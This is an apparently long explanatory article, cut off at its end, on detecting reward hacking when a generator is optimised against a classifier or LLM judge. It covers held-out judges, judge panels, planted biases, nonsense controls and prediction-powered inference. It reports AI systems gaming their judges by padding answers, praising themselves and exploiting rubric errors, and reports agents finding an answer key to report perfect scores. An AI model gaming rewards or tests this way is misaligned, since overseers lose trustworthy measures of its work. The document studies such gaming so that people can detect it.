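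This is weak evidence for any particular remedy, because the final version matched 28 ratings and the original had already matched 25. Human experts had rated 15 of the 54 collections, and a model tuned to their ratings had rated the rest. But four rounds of reasonable changes brought no gain, which suggests that clearer criteria may not be enough to correct a judge.

Detailed instructions for a judge can also give an optimiser more to exploit. One of Wahi's judges checked whether an agent's explanation of a problem in a document matched a human reviewer's. The optimiser rewrote the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with standard phrases full of terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding the problems.

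## Whether other classifiers can expose a gamed score

The publisher needs a measurement other than the training classifier's score to know when to stop optimising. Readers are the obvious choice, but a second classifier is far cheaper and can score every version of the generator. It is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

### How a held-out classifier stops being held out

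A classifier is held out if its scores never reach the optimiser. The plainest violation is using one classifier for both optimisation and evaluation, as many researchers did with Perspective API. Dietz and colleagues measured the effect in TREC RAG 2024, a shared test of systems that find documents for a language model to use. When they reordered each system's results with an LLM judge called Umbrela, human assessors rated the new order higher, so Umbrela was good enough to select documents. But it was much worse at evaluating the results it had reordered. Umbrela and the assessors disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before the reordering. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's labels, but 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

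Two classifiers can also be too similar for one to expose the other's errors. If the publisher trains both on PolyHope, both will learn to count a wish for somebody to choke as hope. LLM judges tend to favour text from their own model family, and Dietz and colleagues warn that this bias may persist across families because the models' training data overlaps.

A held-out classifier's scores can also influence the generator through the developer's choices. Suppose the publisher saves 20 versions of its generator during training, scores 300 stories from each with the held-out classifier and keeps the best version. If all 20 are equally good and single scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the winner will look about 0.027 better than it is. Rescoring the winner on fresh prompts would remove this error but not the classifier's systematic errors. Choosing among 20 versions is weak optimisation,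 but a team that checks the same classifier after every change to its prompts, data and settings optimises against it much more strongly.

Reusing a test set can mislead in the same way. Wahi's judge of code matched 80% of the reference ratings on the 15 collections used to tune its instructions, but 51.9% overall. This implies about 41% on the other 39 collections, although some of the drop may be because a model produced the reference ratings there. In other experiments, Wahi's agents found the answer key. The reported score was 100% on all six test suites for runs that exploited the key, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% for clean runs.

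### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested in detail whether other judges can expose gaming. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A training judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics, for evaluation only.

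A rising reward can mix real improvement with exploited errors. To separate them, the researchers looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge credits now but did not credit 25 training steps earlier. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

Here is how it would work for one of the publisher's stories, with an illustrative rubric:

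| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel judges who mark it met at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main character wants something specific | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| The ending leaves the wish possible | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| A setback makes the wish harder to reach | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |
| Another character offers help | 2 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |
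| No lucky accident solves the problem | 1 | Not met | Not met | 3 of 3 |

The new credits have a total weight of 9, and the panel unanimously rejects one with a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 4/9, or 44%. The setback doesn't count as exploited because only two of the three panel judges reject it. The offer of help doesn't count either, because the training judge was already crediting it at step 100. That old mistake still adds to the reward, so the rate measures how fast errors enter the score, not how many it contains.

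The real runs gave these results:

| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% | 4.1 times |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% | 2.4 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

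With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Generators with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, where the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself prove gaming. Suppose random mistakes lead the training judge to newly credit 10 points' worth of criteria at every checkpoint. If real improvements add 15 points early in training and 5 points later, the rate rises from 40% to 67% even though the generator has exploited nothing. But in that case, about as many old mistakes would disappear at each checkpoint, and the training reward would level off along with the real improvement.

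The two score curves are therefore stronger evidence than the rate. The formula for the observed rate implies that a judge with fixed error rates gives a score that rises and falls with the true share of criteria met. The scores of two such judges can't move in different directions for long, provided each judge's error rates are the same for all criteria. When one curve climbs and the other doesn't, at least one judge's error rates have probably changed.

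GPT-4.1 graded the trained models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge kept nearly all of its gain, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini's weakness as a judge caused the decline.

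The evidence of exploitation is less clear for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections by the panel, but this holds only if those rejections are correct. On about 3,200 labels per subject from medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Its macro-F1, an average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the panel members ranged from 79.4 to 81.3. So when the strong judge credits something that the panel rejects, the panel may well be wrong. GPT-4o-mini scored only 76.3 and 74.5, so its disagreements with the panel are more likely to be its own errors. However, the experts labelled answers from older GPT-4 models, not from the trained generators.

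### Whether a judge from another family settles the matter

The researchers also asked why the training judges gave credit that the panel rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted them into three groups:

- **Partial credit** (36.0%): a criterion asks for several things, and the judge accepts some of them. A hopefulness judge might require a wish and a reason to believe in it, then accept the wish alone.
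- **Reading things in** (34.6%): the judge credits a claim that the answer never makes. It might assume that a daughter will use her father's fishing licence because he kept it.
- **Loose matching** (29.4%): the judge accepts something on the same topic. It might take a conversation about the future as evidence that the future looks better.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures come from the task of checking rubrics rather than from weaknesses particular to one model.

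If that is right, using a judge from another model family may not help much. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained a model to rewrite search queries, with a reward that combined search results and an LLM judge's rubric score. A separate, fixed model then wrote answers from the search results, and two judges from other families rated those answers without the rubric. Adding the rubric to the reward raised the average rating from 0.743 to about 0.755. Bansal and colleagues argue that a model that was only gaming its training reward could not have produced this gain.

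The improvement is probably real, and there are better reasons to think so than the change of family. The trained model wrote only search queries, so it had little opportunity to game a judge of the final answer. The judges also saw the correct answer. A program can check whether the search found an answer in its top three results, and the share of questions for which it did rose from 71.9% to 74.0%.

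Bansal and colleagues report that the two judges' scores differed by a stable amount, with an average standard deviation of about 0.12 per question, and conclude that the judges scored independently. Most of that deviation arises because one judge gives higher scores overall. The judges' averages are 0.21 apart, which alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.11. Two judges with identical biases would produce a similar figure if one consistently scored higher than the other.

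A judge from another family can share the training judge's errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which a judge accepted more and more answers from Qwen3 models as they trained on school maths problems, while their accuracy stayed flat. The errors carried over to judges from other families. This is more direct evidence than the similar failures of Mahmoud and colleagues' two training judges, because both of those judges came from OpenAI and their study counted a failure only when judges from three families had all detected it.

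Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. If every pair of judges has errors that correlate at ρ, then n judges carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models. At that level, a panel of three is worth about two independent judges, and a panel of any size is worth at most 1/0.24, or about four. The paper's own ten judges were worth 3.5, even when all ten agreed. Judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had more similar errors, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, so variety has some value. But neither a different family nor a different style of prompt removed the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven families were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 on questions about whether one sentence follows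 from another, with 100 human labels per question as the standard.

These correlations come from ordinary texts. Optimisation favours texts that the training judge scores wrongly, and an ordinary test set can't show how often a second judge will score those same texts wrongly. It is a useful warning if the second judge's score stops rising. If that score rises too, the generator may have improved, or it may be exploiting an error that both judges share.

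### A stopping signal from the generator itself

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no outside judge. A generator can often follow a rubric much better when the rubric is in its prompt. Training is supposed to teach it to write that way without the rubric, so the researchers measured the remaining gap between the generator with the rubric in its prompt and the generator without it.

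For each prompt, they had the generator write ten answers with the rubric in view. They then calculated how probable each of those answers was under the same generator with and without the rubric. The self-internalisation gap is

gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it

Suppose the publisher's generator writes a story with the rubric in its prompt, and the story's average log-probability per token is −1.2 with the rubric and −1.5 without it. The gap is −0.3, so each token is on average about 0.74 times as likely without the rubric. A gap near zero would mean that the generator now writes much the same stories with or without the rubric.

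In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end. The correlations are weaker evidence for the runs with the strong judge, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate highly. Each setting also had only one training run.

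The gap avoids a second judge's biases, but it depends entirely on the rubric and the generator's ability to follow it. The researchers checked that ability for the weak judge's runs, where the panel consistently gave high marks to answers written with the rubric in view. If the rubric is wrong, the generator can close the gap by learning to write bad answers. Stopping at the best gap also made only a small difference in these experiments. Across the three generator sizes, it left the panel's score at most 0.13% below the score at the best possible stopping point, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the training judge's peak.

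### When every judge applies the same bad rubric

With the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's score rose together, which would normally reassure a developer. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the same three panel models compare the medical answers of the trained and untrained generators. The panel chose the trained generator's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but chose the untrained generator's answer on 78.4% when it did not. Neither comparison ended in a tie on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the panel chose the trained generator's answer with the rubrics and the untrained generator's answer without them.

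The judges had also rated five aspects of every answer and its overall quality, from 1 to 7, without the rubrics:

| Aspect | Untrained generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is the weighting of the rubrics. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing all the ways an answer can go wrong is harder than listing what it should contain. During training, the generator met more of the criteria for inclusion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others. Its answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. The researchers note that this is a correlation.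 They did not train a generator on rubrics with more criteria about faults, which would have tested the explanation directly.

The "rubric-free" judges also had a kind of rubric. Their prompt required them to score conciseness and relevance separately, and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. These instructions favour the untrained generator's style, so the comparison is partly between two sets of instructions, and no human readers judged which set better matched what people want. The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste.

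The conflict was smaller on HealthBench, where criteria about faults carry 22.5% of the weight. Overall quality fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. But the HealthBench score rose for most of the run, so an outside benchmark with expert criteria would not have revealed the decline. If the publisher's rubric requires a wish, a setback and an offer of help, a story can include all three and still be tedious. Another judge using the same rubric can catch false claims that the story contains a setback, but the rubric gives it no basis for marking the story down as dull. Asking for an overall preference without the rubric can reveal the problem, though the standard is vaguer.

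### What two diverging curves prove

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found that scores from a training judge and a stronger judge diverged. They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded answers to new questions with new rubrics. In medicine, the largest model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak.

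The researchers argue that judge bias can't explain why one curve falls while the other rises. A fixed bias makes a judge too generous or too harsh by the same amount throughout, which only moves its whole curve up or down. That is correct for a constant bias, but most of the biases in earlier experiments were towards features, such as ellipses or length, and training changes how common those features are. A bias of this kind can make a curve rise or fall during training even if the judge never changes.

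Suppose first-person stories increase from 10% to 80% of the publisher's output during training. Two illustrative cases show what can go wrong:

| Bias towards first-person stories | True hopefulness | Training judge's average | Second judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in the training judge; the second judge subtracts 15 points | 60, rising to 66 | 60, rising to 66 | 58.5, falling to 54 |
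| The training judge adds 20 points; the second judge adds 15 | 60, falling to 55 | 62, rising to 71 | 61.5, rising to 67 |

In the first case, the curves diverge even though the stories are improving and the training judge is perfectly accurate. In the second, both curves rise while the stories get worse. Diverging curves show that the judges respond differently to some change, but not which judge is right. When the curves rise together, both judges can still be wrong.

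Yang and colleagues concede this, and they support their interpretation by examining the answers, which provided evidence that the curves could not. Late in training, the ordinary generator filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all its science answers reached the length limit. Few readers would disagree with Claude's lower scores for these answers.

Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick always raises the score. All answers to one prompt are graded on the same reduced rubric, which keeps the comparison between them fair. With about half the criteria left out, the average score Claude gave the largest model over steps 400 to 600 was 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science, though peak scores were about the same. Quality in science still fell by 16.4 points, compared with 21.5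 without the remedy, so the method slows the decline but doesn't prevent it.

A second version leaves out similar criteria as a group. If three criteria repeat one demand and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. As a group, they disappear 50% of the time. This version scored up to 2.8 points higher than the first. That largest gain, for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, is also the least certain. The researchers ran only this setting twice, and the first version's two scores, 26.2 and 23.1, differed by more than the gain. In an earlier pair of runs, the first version scored higher than the second.

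### Planting a known bias

A developer rarely knows what bias a judge has, which makes it hard to tell whether a detector works. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias. Their training reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature. The features were certain words, blessing phrases, praise of the answer within the answer, and a particular format. They tracked the ordinary score separately, so they could see when gains in reward came from the bonus.

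Gaming appeared in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Within each of the two datasets, it started sooner when the feature was more common in good answers early in training. Such a feature spreads at first because it accompanies success, and later because of the bonus. The publisher's classifier may therefore be most vulnerable to features that are common in hopeful stories, such as sunrises.

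The researchers compared methods of using the training logs to find where gaming began, without access to the ordinary score. Two monitors, one of which also saw the rewards, judged the generator's reasoning one step at a time and missed three of the six cases. An LLM agent that could compare early and late answers and count suspicious features found all six, with an average error of 20 steps. A story that ends at sunrise looks harmless by itself, and only a comparison over time shows that nearly all stories now end that way. But all six runs contained gaming, so this test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

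Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an LLM compares answers, did not reliably detect gaming. One generator trained with a bonus learned to praise its own answers. It scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction-following, while a generator trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, however, the self-praising generator scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the LLM evaluator rewarded some of the same habits as the bonus. On the medical dataset, Arena-Hard scores did drop with self-praise.

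The ordinary judge could expose the planted biases because it didn't have them. Both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B, so any natural bias toward some feature in that model would have affected the "clean" score too. The experiment is good for testing detectors, but it can't show how often a real second judge will lack the first one's bias.

### Texts that a good judge must reject

The publisher can give a judge texts that are certainly bad, instead of checking whether two judges agree. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) does this for generative perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a fixed language model. Lower scores mean more predictable text and are treated as better. Researchers use the score mainly for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once, because it is hard to calculate how well these models fit real text.

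Franca and Tong built four generators that produce nonsense by design, without any training:

- One picks common tokens at random.
- One does the same for half a passage and then repeats that half.
- One strings together common five-token phrases.
- One cycles through the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, so every passage it produces is identical.

The list of common words had a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text and 19.3 for the best of 12 trained generators. Any score that ranks such a list above almost every trained generator is not measuring quality.

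The same texts can test other measures. Four of the six measures that compared a whole collection of generated texts with real ones ranked all the nonsense generators below every trained one, as did three of the four LLM judges. The fourth judge, MiniMax-M3, rated randomly chosen common tokens above 11 of the 12 trained generators, largely because it declared a tie whenever it rated both texts poor. A publisher that chose this judge for its price could have found the fault in an afternoon by running the same test.

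Good controls imitate the failures the publisher fears. The publisher could shuffle the sentences of a hopeful story, add a cheerful last paragraph to a bleak one, or write a story that merely lists the rubric's criteria. A judge that scores these controls highly is unfit to guide a search. Rejecting them is only a minimum test, because an optimiser may produce bad stories that are much more convincing than the publisher's controls.

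No judge that reads one story at a time can detect a generator that always writes the same good story. If s(x) is the score of story x and G(x) is the probability that the generator writes it, then

average score = Σ G(x)·s(x) ≤ highest possible s(x)

The generator reaches this maximum by writing only top-scoring stories, even if it writes the same one every time. The inequality holds for any classifier, and also for human readers who rate each story separately. Franca and Tong found a milder form of this repetition in the trained generator CoBit-M. It had the best perplexity of the 12 generators, but its texts overlapped heavily with one another, and it had the worst average rank across the six comparisons with real text.

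### Checks on the text itself

Some kinds of gaming leave traces that a simple program can count. The publisher can count them in the output of every version of its generator and compare the results with those from the untrained version.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | Padding, or stories that shrink to almost nothing | Gaming that leaves length unchanged |
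| Shared wording with the prompt, the rubric or a source | Copying | Paraphrase |
| Variety of words within each story | A story that repeats a few words | The same varied story every time |
| Shared wording between stories | Repeated plots, openings and phrases | Repetition within a story |
| Share of stories without a score | Failures that an average hides | Wrong scores |

Length is the easiest measure to track, but it is weak evidence of gaming on its own. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, answers got longer under both judges, including in the runs where the panel's score kept improving. A sudden change in length is a reason to read some of the stories, or to compare old and new ones of similar length. The copying check would have caught the question-answering generators that learned to repeat their sources, although a story that quotes its prompt once may be fine.

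Neither variety check is enough alone, and even together they can fail. Franca and Tong's list of common tokens had the greatest variety within a passage of any generator they tested, but its passages overlapped completely. Their generator that repeats half a passage looked normal on both checks. A third check, for long repeated passages within one story, would catch it. Variety can also drop for good reasons, such as when a generator stops making random mistakes.

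Missing scores matter because an average leaves them out, and a judge may fail most often on the strangest texts. Suppose a classifier scores 94% of the publisher's stories, with an average of 0.80. The true average would be 0.75 if the missing 6% had all scored 0, and 0.81 if they had all scored 1. If a new version of the generator beats the old one by less than that 0.06 range, the publisher should find out why the scores are missing before concluding that the new version is better. The same applies to tests of the judges. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison with science experts, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest agreement of any judge, but its figure covers 2,968 labels, while GPT-5.4's covers 3,170.

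## What held-out human ratings add, and how many are needed

A second classifier used to check the first may make the same mistake. Some researchers therefore hold that only human readers can settle whether the optimised stories became more hopeful. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) builds in this view by defining a text's quality as the average of infinitely many human judgements of it. Under this definition, a random sample of judgements is right on average, whatever the optimiser did.

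Their example of what goes wrong without human readers is ROUGE, a score that counts the words a text shares with a reference text. Entrants in a summarisation contest tuned their systems until their ROUGE scores were indistinguishable from those of human-written summaries, but human evaluators saw hardly any improvement. In question-answering data that Chaganty and colleagues collected, 56% of the distinct answers were correct but still had a ROUGE score below 0.5.

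Human ratings add an estimate free of the classifier's errors and give people a chance to notice faults that nobody had thought to score. Reading ten stories may be enough to notice a common fault, but a useful estimate usually takes hundreds.

### Faults that nobody thought to score

Chaganty and colleagues found such a fault in the answer key. They had people judge the reference answers along with the systems' answers, and the raters judged only 73.5% of the references correct, two points more than the best system. The researchers then inspected 30 of the rejected references and agreed with the raters on about 95% of them. One reference gave "37 to 41 weeks" as the stage of pregnancy at which a mother can feel the fetus move. Two systems gave the same wrong answer and got a perfect ROUGE score, and no score based on overlap with the reference could have detected the error.

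If a fault affects a share f of stories, a random sample of n contains at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a fault in 3% of stories, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including an example. The greeting-card verse that the publisher's classifier overrated appeared in only one story in 1,000, so the same chance of finding it in ordinary output would require about 3,000 stories. But if the publisher keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 stories for each prompt, about 63% of the kept stories contain the verse, and a sample of five has a 99% chance of including an example. Reading a few optimised stories can therefore reveal more than a long study of ordinary ones, because optimisation makes the faults it exploits more common.

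Readers still have to notice the fault and have somewhere to report it. The publisher could ask them what is wrong with a story before asking how hopeful it is. It could also give each reader several stories at once, because an opening line repeated across stories looks normal in any one of them. If readers find a fault, the publisher should use a fresh sample to count how often it occurs, since the sample in which they found it probably contains more examples than usual.

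### One hundred labels against ten thousand scores

The sentiment experiment by Saaro and colleagues shows how much a large automatic count and a small human sample can differ. The researchers asked each generator for 3,500 positive, 3,500 negative and 3,000 neutral stories, each under five sentences long. A typical failure was "Money", a story meant to be neutral in which a woman wins a jackpot and feels her worries lift. The two human raters initially agreed on 257 of the 300 stories they labelled.

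For Llama-2-7B, GPT-5 rated 74.3% of the stories as successes, while people rated 80% that way. Almost all of the gap comes from successes that GPT-5 missed. In the published error counts, it rejected 10 of the 80 stories that people accepted, and accepted only one of the 18 failures.

The classifiers' counts also led to far too much certainty. Based on the human labels, the probability that Llama-3.3-70B was better than Llama-2-7B was 85%. Treating the small sentiment model's labels as error-free reduced it to practically zero. With GPT-5's labels, the order of that pair was the same as with the human labels, but the order of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B was reversed, with a probability of 33% compared with 66% from the human labels.

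The human sample doesn't explain the small model's reversal. That model missed 31% of the successes from both Llama generators, which suggests equal error rates, but 80 to 87 successes per generator are too few to rule out a difference of several points. Still, a sample of 100 human labels gives a realistic margin of error, while the automatic count has a tiny margin around a figure that may be several points off.

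### Bayesian classify-and-count

Saaro and colleagues combine the two sources with a method called Bayesian classify-and-count. It treats the true success rate p and the classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates as three unknowns and works out which combinations of values fit all the data. For GPT-5 and Llama-2-7B, it works like this:

1. Start with the human labels. If people accept 80 of 100 stories, p follows a Beta(81, 21) distribution, which puts it between roughly 71% and 87%.
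2. Compare the classifier with the same labels. GPT-5 accepted 70 of the 80 successes, so its true-positive rate follows Beta(71, 11). It accepted one of 18 failures, so its false-positive rate follows Beta(2, 18).
3. Take a possible value for each of the three unknowns and use the classify-and-count formula to predict the share of unlabelled stories that the classifier accepts. Then calculate how probable the actual count would be if that prediction were right.
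4. Multiply this probability by the probabilities of the three values from the first two steps. Repeating this for very many combinations gives a distribution for p.

If p is 0.80 and the true-positive and false-positive rates are 0.80 and 0.05, GPT-5 should accept 65% of the stories. It accepted 74.3%, so this combination is practically impossible. But p = 0.80 with rates of 0.90 and 0.115 gives 74.3%, and so does p = 0.84 with rates of 0.875 and 0.05. The automatic scores rule out many combinations, but they fit both of these equally well.

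After this correction, all three classifiers ranked the generators in the same order as the human labels. The probability that Llama-3.3-70B was better than Llama-2-7B became 74% with the small sentiment model, 89% with Llama-3.2-3B and 97% with GPT-5.

### Why 9,900 scores were worth about 100 labels

Saaro and colleagues measured how much the automatic scores helped by calculating how many human labels alone would have given an equally precise estimate, then subtracting the 100 they had. For stories, the 9,900 remaining automatic scores added as much precision as 28 to 104 extra human labels, depending on the classifier and generator. The gain was largest with GPT-5 as the classifier and Llama-3.3-70B as the generator. In one test with generated images, the scores made the estimate less precise, equivalent to losing 33 human labels.

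The value is low because everything known about the classifier's errors comes from the same 100 labels. More automatic scores pin down the share of stories that the classifier accepts, but they don't show how many of its verdicts are wrong. If verdicts and human labels correlate at ρ, the verdicts account for ρ² of the variance in the labels, and only people can supply the rest. With unlimited automatic scores, n human labels are therefore worth roughly

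n / (1 − ρ²)

For the nine pairs of classifier and generator in the story experiment, applying this rule to the published error counts gives between 29 and 102 extra labels, close to the reported range. For individual pairs, the result differs from the reported number by up to 22 labels.

The rule also implies that a good classifier makes human labels more useful but can't replace them. In a simulation with 500 human labels and a classifier as accurate as GPT-5, the automatic scores were as useful as about 480 extra human labels. The publisher would learn more from 400 more human readings than from a million more automatic scores.

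### Control variates and prediction-powered inference

Simpler formulas can combine the same two sources. Chaganty and colleagues used control variates, a standard way of reducing noise in simulations. They rescale the automatic score g so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across all the texts, then calculate

estimate = average of (human rating − α·g) over the rated texts

where α is the covariance of human quality and automatic score. If the rated stories happen to score above average, they are probably a little better than the whole collection, and the formula lowers the estimate accordingly. It needs a random sample of rated texts and automatic scores for many more.

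The number of ratings needed falls by a factor of

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

where γ is the variance between raters of the same text divided by the variance in true quality between texts. Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator with the same score can guarantee a greater saving. In practice they saved only 7–13%, partly because their scores were poor. Raters' noise sets a limit as well. For the overall quality of summaries γ was 1.00, so even a perfect score could only have halved the number of ratings. With error-free raters γ is 0, and the factor becomes the 1/(1 − ρ²) of the rule above.

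Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the automatic scores instead and use the human labels to correct them:

estimate = average score of unlabelled texts − average of (score − label) over labelled texts

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(variance of (score − label)/n + variance of score/N)

for n labelled and N unlabelled texts. The method assumes nothing about how good the classifier is. It does assume that the labelled and unlabelled texts come from the same source and that the classifier did not learn from these labels.

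A poor classifier can make this estimate less precise than the labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids that by giving the scores a weight λ:

estimate = average label + λ · (average score of unlabelled texts − average score of labelled texts)

A weight λ of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the classifier. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with yes-or-no labels and the best λ, no other method that relies only on random labelling is more precise in large samples. It also proves that even the original method beats correcting the count with measured error rates.

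Researchers now apply these methods to LLM judges. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the approach to search engines, where people label single documents but the metric describes a whole page of results. The paper tests it on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two versions of a product.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tests the error-rate correction on votes from Chatbot Arena. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time but were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat having people label the same number of test texts directly. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad texts must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to help. GPT-4.1-mini met this condition on an easier benchmark.

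### An estimate for the hopeful stories

Suppose the publisher has 10,000 unlabelled stories from its generator before optimisation, and the classifier labels 35% of them hopeful. Readers label another 200, drawn at random, and find 60 hopeful. The classifier flags 54 of those 60 and 14 of the other 140, or 68 in all. (These figures are illustrative, like the rest of the publisher's.)

In this sample, the classifier flags 34% of stories where readers find 30%, so it is four points too generous. Prediction-powered inference subtracts this from the full count:

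0.35 − (0.34 − 0.30) = 0.31

For the margin of error, the score exceeds the label in 14 stories and falls short in 6, which gives the difference a variance of 0.098. The margin is then

1.96 · √(0.098/200 + 0.228/10,000) = 0.044

The estimate is 31%, plus or minus 4.4 points. Human labels alone would give 30%, plus or minus 6.4 points, and it would take about 410 human-labeled stories to match the first estimate's precision. PPI++ with the best weight, about 0.73, gives 30.7%, plus or minus 4.1 points.

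### Why the labels must come from the optimised generator

Now the publisher optimises the generator against this classifier. The classifier flags 62% of 10,000 new stories, and the publisher decides to save money by reusing the error rates from the old labels, 0.9 and 0.1. The correction gives

(0.62 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.65

with a 95% interval from 58% to 72%. Hopeful stories seem to have doubled.

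But optimisation has filled the stories with sunrises, which the classifier scores as hopeful. When readers label 200 of the new stories, they find only 50 hopeful. The classifier still detects hope, flagging 47 of those 50, but it also flags 78 of the other 150, so its false-positive rate has risen from 10% to 52%.

| Method | Human labels | Hopeful stories | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | None | 62% | 61–63% |
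| Correction with old error rates | 200 from before optimisation | 65% | 58–72% |
| Labels alone | 200 new | 25% | 19–31% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 200 new | 24.5% | 17–32% |
| PPI++ | 200 new | 24.8% | 19–30% |

Correcting the count with the old error rates makes an already inaccurate figure slightly worse. It also produces an interval that looks credible but allows only for the small number of old labels, not for a change in the classifier's errors. The fresh labels are too few to establish that hopefulness fell, because the drop from about 31% to 25% is within the combined margin of error, but they are enough to rule out a figure near 65%. They also show that the classifier has become much less useful. Its verdicts explained 60% of the variance in readers' labels before optimisation and 14% afterwards, so PPI++ is hardly more precise than the labels alone.

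*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a real reversal of this kind, without any optimisation. Two judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology exam questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the raw verdicts put it 12 to 13 points lower. Correcting the verdicts with a single set of error rates for both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points with one judge and 21.8 with the other, and neither 95% interval came near the true difference. Both judges were much worse at recognising Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

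The paper recommends publishing tpr − fpr for each model, and the difference between models, before anyone relies on shared error rates. Shared rates can still mislead after this check. In mathematics, the difference was small enough to be due to chance and the two models were practically equal, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* argues that developers can reuse old labels if the judge's error rates depend only on whether a text is truly good or bad. Those rates then stay the same when the share of good texts changes, so the error-rate correction remains valid with old labels, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased. This assumption is reasonable when, for example, a company asks the same generator harder questions. It is hard to defend after optimisation, which favours texts that the classifier wrongly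 accepts.

### Which stories to label

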